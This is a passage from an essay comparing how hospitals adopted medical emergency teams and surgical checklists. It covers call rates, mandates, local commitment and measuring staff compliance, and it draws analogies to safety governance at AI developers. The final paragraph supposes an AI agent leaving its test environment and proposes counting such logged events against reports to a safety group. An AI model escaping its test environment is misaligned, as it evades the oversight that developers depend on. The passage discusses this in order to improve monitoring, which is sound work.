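Staff also may not have called the teams enough. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports on a single hospital where the team did seem to save lives, and compares it with MERIT. Staff at that hospital made 48.7 emergency calls per 1,000 patients after twelve months of preparation, while staff in MERIT made 8.7 per 1,000 admissions after four months. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the single hospital counted only patients who had just had major surgery and were more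 likely to need help.

A call rate also doesn't measure how often staff failed to call when they should have. If nine patients in every 1,000 met the criteria, 8.7 calls would mean that staff called almost every time they should have and the teams didn't help much. If 50 met them, most of the patients the teams were meant for never saw one. A hospital should drop the team in the first case and train its nurses to call in the second.

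How long a team has been in service may also matter. *Medical emergency teams are associated with reduced mortality* (Tobin and Santamaria, 2012) used government records from hospitals across Melbourne and found lower death rates after a team had been in service for two years. MERIT's teams had operated for only six months when the trial ended. However, the Melbourne hospitals weren't chosen at random, and they could have made other improvements when they introduced the teams.

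### Mandate, local commitment and measured use

Scotland is a counterexample to the idea, suggested by Ontario and South Carolina, that copying works when hospitals volunteer and fails when a government orders it. Scotland also required hospitals to use the surgical checklist, but as part of a national programme in which they worked together on safety. The 2024 review of checklist studies gives a relative fall of 36.6% in deaths among surgical patients there, with no similar trend among other patients. A general improvement in Scottish hospitals is therefore an unlikely explanation, though surgery might have been getting safer for other reasons.

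| Where | How hospitals came to adopt the practice | What researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight pilot hospitals | Chosen as pilot sites, each with a local leader | Before and after | Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% |
| Ontario | Required, with limited support | Before and after | No significant fall in deaths |
| South Carolina | Voluntary, with a twelve-part programme | Hospitals that finished and all others | 22% difference in deaths |
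| Scotland | Required, within a national collaboration | Surgical and other patients over time | Surgical deaths fell by 36.6% |
| Michigan | Voluntary, with regular joint meetings | Before and after | Infections fell by 66% |
| England | Run by a government agency, nearly all units joined | Units in the programme and units waiting | Infections fell equally in both |
| MERIT | Assigned at random | Hospitals with and without teams | No significant benefit |

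A mandate seems to matter less than the help that comes with it. It can still be useful to people who already want change, as it was to the English leaders who told their colleagues that they no longer had a choice. At an AI developer, a head of safety who has wanted earlier access to test results for years could likewise use the White House accord to get it. A developer without such a person would more likely set up a token review body, similar to a hospital safety team that meets by email.

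The evidence that local commitment helps is suggestive but weaker than it looks, because commitment was not assigned at random. Hospitals with determined leaders probably also have better nurses, more money or less turnover, and any of these could reduce deaths. It is also easy to find commitment in hindsight at a hospital that did well. A better trial would give every hospital the same checklist and randomly choose half of them for extra help, such as paid time for a senior surgeon to lead the work and visits from staff at a hospital that already uses the checklist smoothly. If those hospitals did better, the improvement could be attributed to the extra help.

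The cheapest way to improve these trials is to measure whether staff use the practice, and failing to do so undermines several of them. Ontario had certificates of compliance, which can't show whether a checklist didn't help or staff didn't use it. The English observers could tell because they were in the room. For an emergency team, the hospital needs to count both the patients who met the criteria for a call and the calls staff made.

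An AI developer could keep the same two figures for its safety advisory group. Suppose its rules require engineers to notify the group whenever an agent leaves its test environment. Each month, someone outside the engineering team could search the company's logs for these events and count how many the group heard about within a day. If the group heard about three of 12, the company would know to find out first why nobody had reported the other nine, and only then consider rewriting the group's charter.
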